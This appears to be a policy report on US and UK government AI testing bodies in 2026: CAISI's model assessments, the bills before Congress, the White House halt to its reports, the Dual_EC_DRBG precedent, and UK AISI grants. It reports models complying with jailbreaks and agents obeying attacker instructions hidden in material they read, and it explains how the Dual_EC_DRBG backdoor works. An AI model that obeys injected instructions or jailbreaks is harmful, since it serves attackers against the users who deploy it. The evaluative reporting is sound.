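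Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even after identifying a possible harmful use for a question, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The test only indirectly measures how much a model would help a beginner make something dangerous. A direct test would compare beginners with and without the model.

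The partnership also lets a private company publish what the centre does not. Scale released its findings in October 2026, while the centre's own public reports on models were still on hold. Scale has its own interests. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of the company in 2025, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it could "easily" build more such tests for the government. The partnership gives the centre expertise it can't afford to hire, but it also makes the centre rely on a firm with ties to the industry it tests.

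### What the centre measures in Chinese models

The centre's assessments of Chinese models are its clearest response to the 2025 mandate. At the end of September 2025, it released an evaluation of leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

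The best American model did better than DeepSeek's models on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. In the centre's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions that the centre had hidden in material they were reading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

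Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the report treated ordinary weaknesses as a security threat and offered no evidence of a backdoor or of data secretly leaving users' computers. His objection is a good answer to some of the politicians' claims, but it doesn't undermine the measurements, because an AI agent that obeys an attacker is a serious problem for the company using it even if nobody in China planned the weakness.

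The political test is easier to criticise because the centre looked for narratives that favour the Chinese government but had no matching test for falsehoods that favour Washington. A model trained in America was therefore very unlikely to come out worst. The choice made sense for officials worried about Chinese influence, but a buyer in Brazil can't use the results to judge which model is more politically reliable overall.

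The comparison also needs some care because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Anyone who runs such a model can add filters around it, while companies that sell closed models usually supply their own safeguards. The 94% figure is a fair warning to someone who installs DeepSeek without adding protections, but it overstates the danger of a service that adds good ones.

The centre's mandate only partly explains its attention to Chinese models. UK AISI has no instruction to track adversaries, but its own tests also found Chinese models behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. That makes it less likely that the American centre invented the gap to please its department. Open models are also easier to report on, because the centre can download them without permission and their developers can't withdraw access over embarrassing findings, as American companies can.

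The centre can easily publish weaknesses in Chinese models, but it may address weaknesses in American ones privately with the developer. Even if every test were fair, this could lead someone who read only the published reports to overestimate the gap between Chinese and American models. The criticism applies less to the centre's 2024 work, which included published pre-deployment tests of American models, conducted jointly with UK AISI.

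NIST's public updates also include the later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to Transformer, the halt to the centre's model reports began that same month. If the centre published the assessment after the halt, the restriction was looser for Chinese models than for American ones. Otherwise, we can't infer anything about the restriction from it. The mandate probably affects which questions the centre asks and which answers officials advertise more than it affects the scores.

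### The bills in Congress

Three main proposals in 2026 would have written the centre into law, an idea both parties supported. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind two of the proposals, argued that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the centre in law but wanted it to concentrate on standards. Obernolte put more weight on evaluations, which he called essential for the regulators of individual industries. A statute would settle this difference only if it specified the centre's priorities.

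The first proposal was a Senate bill, S.3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 26 February, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the bill would keep the centre at NIST and establish work with the national laboratories to create places to test AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that it would also require work on detecting AI-generated content, which had disappeared from the centre's mandate in 2025. An earlier version passed the same committee in 2024 but went no further.

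The most ambitious proposal was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. FedScoop reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre in fiscal 2027–2029. The draft would have the commerce secretary set up the centre but does not name NIST as its home. Transformer takes this to mean that the centre would leave NIST but stay in the commerce department. The centre would also license private auditors to check frontier developers, which is much closer to regulation than its current work.

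Many Democrats opposed the draft because it would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models. Its drafters split it up, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting that bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

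The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) went furthest in Congress. As drafted in June, it would establish the centre inside NIST and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032, which is $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

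Obernolte proposed raising the authorisation to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science Committee. Transformer reports that a procedural rule had capped the amount at $20 million. He also withdrew an amendment to let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed. The June draft allows 15 appointments outside the normal federal pay rules.

The draft lets the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This is better than having no rule on publication, because it makes clear who decides. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the draft sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal, so a secretary who disliked a report could replace the director with someone more cautious.

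The draft would give companies firmer protection. It exempts information that they give the centre from freedom of information requests, forbids its publication without their consent, and bars any level of government from using it to regulate their related activities. These rules might persuade a reluctant developer to share a model. They could also let the developer block unfavourable findings by arguing that the centre's own test results reveal confidential information about the model. Congress could prevent this by stating that the centre may publish its findings once it has removed genuine secrets.

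Other provisions would strengthen the centre without giving it powers over companies. It could run classified as well as unclassified evaluations, send its assessments directly to the National Security Council, and exchange information and staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in adversary countries. Permission for these exchanges would give cooperation with UK AISI a clear legal basis, but would not oblige the US to cooperate. The draft drops two tasks from the centre's present mandate, opposing foreign regulation and ensuring "dominance" of standards. It merely permits the secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST. The whole section would expire after five years.

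The House Science Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said Congress might combine it with related bills for a vote in December.

None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be introduced again in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. The centre's bill has enough support in both parties to survive that change, but Obernolte will no longer be in the majority, which decides when the House votes.

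## The halt to the US centre's public reports in 2026

No statute protects the US centre's director or its right to publish, and in 2026 the Trump administration interfered with both. The administration has explained very little about these decisions, so most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials.

### Two directors gone in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. He lost the post within days, and accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a Commerce official's explanation that the department had changed direction and selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House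 had abruptly asked him to resign, an account that also appeared in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the secretary of war had declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The NSA was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

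The department's version doesn't contradict the others, since it gives no reason for the change of direction. The link to Anthropic comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible. Burns's career was publicly known, so if the White House did discover it late, Commerce had probably not cleared the appointment properly. A former Anthropic employee who tests Anthropic's models also has an obvious conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to sell any shares and stay out of certain decisions. No official publicly gave the conflict as the reason for removing him.

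His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, as first reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. Commerce confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and no public evidence connects it to the halt in publication. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but the post was still vacant in November.

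### The executive order of 2 June

In May the Commerce Department took down its web notice about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation.

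The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, which are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

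The order does not mention the centre. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult either official about a particular model. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing.

### What officials stopped

On 9 June the Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre could still test models and share its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not deny the instruction.

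Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown, but it seems to have been much broader than the order required. The order does not forbid the centre from publishing, and its classified tests cover only hacking, whereas the centre also studies biological and chemical risks.

The halt was also supposed to be temporary. The administration had finished the framework by early August, but in November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials may regard the order as not yet fully implemented, or they may have let a temporary measure continue.

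Companies could still quote the centre's findings while it was unable to publish freely. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said during that summer's dispute over export controls that the centre's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This may well have been accurate, but without a report from the centre, outsiders could not see which attacks the researchers had tried or whether they had expressed any reservations.

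### Why a report on GLM-5.2 still appeared

The centre still published a report on at least one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, during the halt. The model came out on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The centre completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). No official has announced a general exemption for foreign models, and the White House may have approved this report individually.

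Three weeks before the release, the Republican senator Ted Budd had asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre's reports on DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report was the kind of work he wanted the centre to publish, but there is no evidence that his letter led to its release.

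CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also gives new results for American models, comparing them on two hacking tests, among others. In the first, models try to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and are scored on the share of possible steps towards a full attack that they complete. The second consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
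|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |

The centre ran these tests with the American developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Officials let it publish how well Mythos Preview can attack a browser, five weeks after they had reportedly stopped its assessments over national security. Either they judged such scores harmless, or they objected to them less in a report that showed American models ahead.

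The findings on GLM-5.2 itself were mixed. The centre judged it roughly equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exercises on building software exploits, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But no publicly known attack hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and the centre said it was probably more robust against such attacks than other open models. The centre would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to discredit a Chinese product.

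The report has no section on censorship or propaganda. The centre had covered this subject in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) listed censorship among the risks. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask why the centre had stopped publishing such findings and about its lack of a permanent director (Khanna, 2026). A small team may have dropped the subject to save time, but if officials removed it, they had some control even over reports on Chinese models.

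In late November, the news section of the centre's website still showed its assessment of GLM-5.2. The centre's partner Scale AI had published DualChem in October despite the halt. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government should be the one to analyse the results and make policy decisions. But DualChem gives a company's general findings about some 30 models, which are a poor substitute for the centre's judgement of a particular model.

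### A confidential framework

The administration finished its testing framework on time but did not publish it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", but the public could not tell what standard the model had met.

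On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models. Their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) lists six addressees at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the White House, which suggests how unclear it was who was in charge. The senators argued that an unpredictable, secret process could drive customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and said that the process ultimately needed a basis in law.

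The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, also urged the White House to release the framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The office of the national cyber director later declined to hand over key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

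There are fair reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, including the test questions and anything that would tell attackers what the NSA considers hard to defend. Publishing the rules for choosing models, the time limit for a review and the process for challenging a decision would tell attackers much less.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

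This would give the NSA a competent second opinion. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and several of the proposed centres already work for the agencies whose decisions they would check. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The public would see test results only if the government agreed to release them.

### Reporting to the White House

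In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information first reported the plan, citing a White House official, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised the report. The official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

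A senior Commerce official gave a different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his post. If the official is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing. The Journal's sources, however, said some officials were upset at his growing influence.

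On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions. This arrangement may be a looser version of the October plan, and it is unclear from the story whether the three officials ever moved.

An informal arrangement is in some ways worse for accountability than a formal transfer, which would at least show whom to ask. On paper the centre still belongs to NIST, so Congress would question Raman or Lutnick about a report that somebody at the White House had stopped.

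The administration has also turned to AI companies to check themselves. At the end of September, companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that committed them to internal controls and outside auditors. In early December, their representatives met US officials to discuss next steps. The companies promised to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and wanted an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

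Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role this leaves for government testing. Outside auditors could do useful work, since a small federal team cannot examine every model. But a developer can dismiss an auditor it has hired or limit what the auditor sees, which is partly why governments set up their own testers.

### Security, influence or silence

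Officials who want security agencies in control have a reasonable argument. Models such as Mythos can find flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, and attackers could learn of those flaws from a report before anyone has fixed them. The June order created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for such flaws and release fixes, and a civilian centre that published on its own schedule could disrupt that work. Budd wanted the centre to keep publishing but accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential.

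This justifies a security review of cyber findings and a delay while companies make repairs, but not an open-ended halt that also covers other subjects. The GLM-5.2 report further weakens the case for a broad halt, because the centre evidently could publish hacking scores for leading American models without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

Another argument is that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This would address a weakness, since its tests seem to have had little effect on the June decision to impose export controls. Britain moved its institute closer to the prime minister in 2026 and later gave it more funding, and the institute kept publishing unflattering findings about named models. Closeness to a political leader therefore does not have to stop a testing body from publishing. But the American officials were moving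 closer to Cairncross, who had already told the centre to stop publishing.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or hold back findings for political reasons or to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with one developer could release a damaging report about that developer and keep quiet about a similar fault in a competitor's model. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the fear is reasonable because the White House seems to have removed a director over his former employer, and nobody outside the government can see which reports it has stopped.

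The evidence that officials halted publication to please the industry is weaker. In early June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. It also discussed the centre's importance with administration officials, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the sophistication of the centre's tests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, was more worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

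OpenAI had its own good reasons to support the centre. The centre's engineers had already found security flaws in one of OpenAI's products, and they could not block a release. Analysts told the Journal that the process in the June order might complicate companies' release plans if security officials judged a model risky. A favourable result from a government laboratory can also help a company under suspicion, as Anthropic tried to show in the export dispute.

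Developers and the public both gain when a tester finds a fault in time to fix it. Their interests conflict if the fault is still there at release, because customers then need to know about it and the developer would usually prefer that they didn't. Press accounts of OpenAI's support mention the centre's money and powers but not its right to publish. A developer could be content with a well-funded centre that reports privately to it and to the government. Customers and smaller companies would lose the most from that arrangement, and they have much less chance to make their case to officials.

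### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has compromised its work to accommodate a security agency before, and later repaired much of the damage. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. NIST's 2006 standard for generating them offered four methods, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers to give other points on it. It also has a secret number *s*, which changes at every step. If x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, the next secret number and the current output are

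sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)  and  rᵢ = x(sᵢQ)

The generator releases all but 16 bits of *r* and keeps *s* secret. If *P* and *Q* have no known relationship, recovering the secret number from the output is practically impossible. But someone who chose the points could have set *P* equal to *dQ* and kept *d*.

That person can recover the point sᵢQ by trying only about 65,000 values for the missing bits. Multiplying it by *d* gives dsᵢQ, which equals sᵢP, and the horizontal coordinate of that point is the next secret number. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces, which may include the keys that protect a message.

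Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points, and the standard did not explain where they came from. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency kept *d*. NIST left the method in place for another six years, until the New York Times reported in September 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard.

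Within days of the story coming out, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 it dropped the method from a new draft of the standard. NIST's main outside advisory committee asked a panel of experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, to examine what had gone wrong.

In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside researchers, and be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST issued new rules for developing cryptographic standards. The rules included commitments to work openly and to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. NIST was still legally required to consult the agency.

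More in-house expertise would help model testing just as much. The centre can question an NSA judgement about a model only if its staff can run comparable tests, and it has lost staff as well as two directors. It could also easily copy the practice of acknowledging other agencies' contributions. In each report, it could name the agencies that helped design the tests and say whether any of them had asked for cuts.

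An outside inquiry would also work if some of its members had security clearances. NIST's advisory committee still exists and could examine how officials decide which assessments to publish. It could issue a public report with a classified annex, much as the five senators proposed for the administration's reply.

Public comment on drafts could help improve the centre's general methods, but outsiders can't review secret test questions, and a consultation would take too long for a report on a single model. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole method. Nobody outside the government can examine the NSA's classified benchmark in the same way. Outsiders can test a model after its release and see whether the official judgement was plausible, but only if they know what that judgement was.

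Withdrawal is harder for the centre to copy. NIST could tell everyone to use one of the other three methods in its standard, but the centre cannot withdraw a model, and nobody can once the developer has released the weights.

The reforms also dealt with a different kind of interference, involving a flawed document that NIST published in 2006. In 2026 the centre could not publish its reports at all, and better review of drafts would not help with that. Congress or the administration would need to name the official who can block a report, require written reasons and set a date for reconsidering the decision. A public list of completed tests would also show when a report was missing.

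NIST could make most of the earlier repairs on its own authority. It probably cannot do that now, because Raman already runs the centre and the instruction to stop publishing came from the White House.

A government that keeps a weakness secret can also endanger itself. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point *Q* in Juniper's version of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic. Officials who hold back a finding about an AI model take a similar risk, because attackers may discover the same fault while the model's users don't know about it.

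## Public grants for outside researchers, and company money in them

White House officials could halt the US centre's reports because its staff work for the government. They would find it much harder to silence a university researcher who only holds a government grant. UK AISI has opened three grant schemes for outside researchers since 2024, and AI companies have helped fund the largest.

### Why a public body pays outsiders

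No testing body can employ everyone whose knowledge it needs. An economics professor at Yale is unlikely to join the British civil service, but may well spend part of a year on a problem the AI Safety Institute wants solved. The institute also hoped to find research groups it had overlooked, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), its guide for applicants to the first grant scheme.

Outsiders can also do work that doesn't suit officials. A mathematical theory of AI oversight may take years to prove useful, while staff at the AI Security Institute have to test whatever developers release next. Academics, unlike civil servants, can also campaign publicly against a minister's policy, although the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) forbids applicants to spend grant money on lobbying.

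Unlike civil servants, who publish in the name of ministers, grantees publish as employees of a university or charity, and no minister has to approve their papers unless the grant agreement requires it. But the institute still chooses the subjects and the winners, so grantees have more freedom in their conclusions than in what they study.

### The systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund

In late 2024 the institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each for early projects on systemic AI safety. This means protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI in use, rather than making the AI itself less dangerous. Applicants could study how health, education, the media or the law might be vulnerable to frontier AI over the next two to five years. A British organisation had to lead each project, but it could pass up to 30% of the money to partners abroad.

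Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the reviews. The first reviewers came from outside both the institute and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the funders' parent body. The organisers could choose part of the shortlist by lot, which spares reviewers from ranking very similar applications and leaves less room for favouritism. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice.

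By mid-2025 the AI Security Institute had chosen 20 projects, according to its *Grants* page. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts these awards at about £4 million. Granted, a website that lists funding opportunities, gives £8.5 million for the whole programme. The institute planned larger grants for a second phase and used the first mainly to find good subjects for them.

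Grantees own the intellectual property from these projects. Unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing, they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and must release any software under an open-source licence. This goes further than a right to publish, because grantees cannot simply withhold awkward findings.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offered universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world £50,000 to £200,000 a project, enough for at least 25 projects. Its subjects, such as cyberattacks, misuse and human oversight of AI systems, were closer to the institute's own work. Institute researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals before the final assessment.

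AISI first planned to pay grantees only when they finished, but switched to monthly payments in arrears after applicants complained that small organisations could not wait that long. Monthly payment also means that the institute reviews progress before it releases each instalment.

### What the Alignment Project funds

The Alignment Project is much bigger. The AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for research on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that would not try. The institute set out both problems in *Our priority research areas*.

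The winning projects extend well beyond computer science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Among other topics, they are studying memory. A developer can design an AI system to forget things, which gives its overseers a way to influence its behaviour that no employer has over a person.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might predict the results of training and steer training towards safer ones.

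LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own initiative. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how much to trust it.

In February 2026 new partners brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, though some of it may be computing credits. Most grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, however, the institute said on its website for *The Alignment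 Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It gave no reason on that site, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Who pays for it

The institute's partners include public bodies such as UKRI, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Schmidt Sciences and several other charities and investors also contribute. Four partners are technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

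OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million, and nearly half of the money added in February. The announcements give no figures for the other three companies, so the companies' combined share is at least that much. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the project is a public fund with some company help or closer to a joint venture.

AWS supplies much of the computing power. Researchers can also receive API credits, which let them use a company's model over the internet without having a copy of it. University groups could rarely afford experiments on this scale otherwise. For-profit applicants may get venture capital from private funders in exchange for a share of the business.

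Although the fund is presented as a single total, the terms of a grant depend partly on who pays for it. The institute told applicants that projects it funded directly should last 4 to 6 months, while the project's grants in general could run for 6 to 24 months. The short limit probably suits the government's financial year, but it gives researchers planning longer work a reason to hope for a private funder. Publication terms also depend on the funder.

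### Whether contributors choose the winners

The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Institute staff called research sponsors reviewed the short first applications and shortlisted 101. The sponsors then spent three or four weeks helping those applicants with their proposals. They could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions. Applications had to be relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and come from a team able to do the work.

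The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This gave Anthropic and AWS, which were partners from the start, a possible role in selection. No public evidence shows that either company used the option or changed a decision, but the written provision is evidence against any claim that contributors had no say.

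OpenAI's position is different because it joined late. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already approved. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025, the institute planned to decide by November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. At the average award, the £5.6 million grant would pay for about a dozen projects.

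At least three of the project's expert advisers, who the AI Security Institute says will guide its "direction and research focus", have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though the government's list of advisers gives only his university post. Bengio's nonprofit won a grant.

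Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the published guidance gives the advisers no vote on individual grants. The institute promised that assessors would consider conflicts of interest. But it did not name the selection board in that guidance or explain how it would treat an adviser's own organisation, so readers cannot check whether the LawZero decision was fair.

### The terms on publication and intellectual property

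Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. The AI Security Institute replied that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check before releasing results. It said government grants would generally follow standard rules, while projects with venture capital might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information.

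Some flexibility is reasonable, since a researcher who finds a way to defeat a widely used safeguard should warn the developer before telling everyone else. A fixed period for repairs would allow time for this. The institute's answer leaves applicants unsure whether a funder could also delay a paper for other reasons. They would find out only when they negotiated with the funder, when they badly wanted the money, and the institute warned that the funding agreement was typically not negotiable.

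Researchers own what they invent, but the project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. It could therefore pass a new safety method to OpenAI or Anthropic at no charge. This makes sense for safety research, which helps only if developers adopt it. But a company that contributes to the project may also get useful research fairly cheaply.

The institute also has some financial hold over grantees. The AI Security Institute's *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement* makes the recipient responsible for securing repayment if the government asks for it under the terms, even when the recipient has already passed the money to its partners. If a project can't be completed, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of it back. These are normal protections for public money, but a small charity would hesitate to quarrel with a funder that could use them.

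### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced a lab that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Unlike UK AISI, it will be an independent nonprofit outside any ministry. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a British strategy to create AI institutions outside existing departments. Eastern Eye noted that the government had not yet given details of the lab's remit and operations.

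According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's description, the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, with technical support. Both companies will also give the lab trusted access, meaning access to capable models that they don't offer to everyone.

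If Anthropic gives the full amount, the companies will supply two-thirds of the £300 million. If it gives nothing, OpenAI will supply half of a £200 million total. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes the credits as going to the wider biosecurity initiative, which includes another £65 million of public money for countermeasures against pathogens. If so, the companies' share of its funding is at most 55%.

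| What the total includes | Public money | Company credits | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, with Anthropic's full contribution | £100m | £200m | 67% |
| Lab, with OpenAI's contribution only | £100m | £100m | 50% |
| Wider initiative, with both in full | £165m | £200m | 55% |

None of the announced company contribution is cash, so the government has to pay for salaries, equipment and everything else that a model can't supply, unless the philanthropic donations it hopes for arrive. The £200 million presumably reflects the prices that the companies charge their customers. The credits probably cost the companies less than that to provide, and perhaps much less.

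A lab with cash can change suppliers if a model disappoints or its price rises, but OpenAI credits can't be spent at Anthropic. Researchers who spend two years building tools around one company's model may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. The company also decides which models remain available and on what terms.

This dependence is worse for labs that work on pathogens. Developers train their models to refuse many questions about dangerous organisms, so these labs need special permission as well as credits. A company could withdraw that permission without reducing its stated contribution. The US government could also cut off access, as it did with its export restrictions in June 2026.

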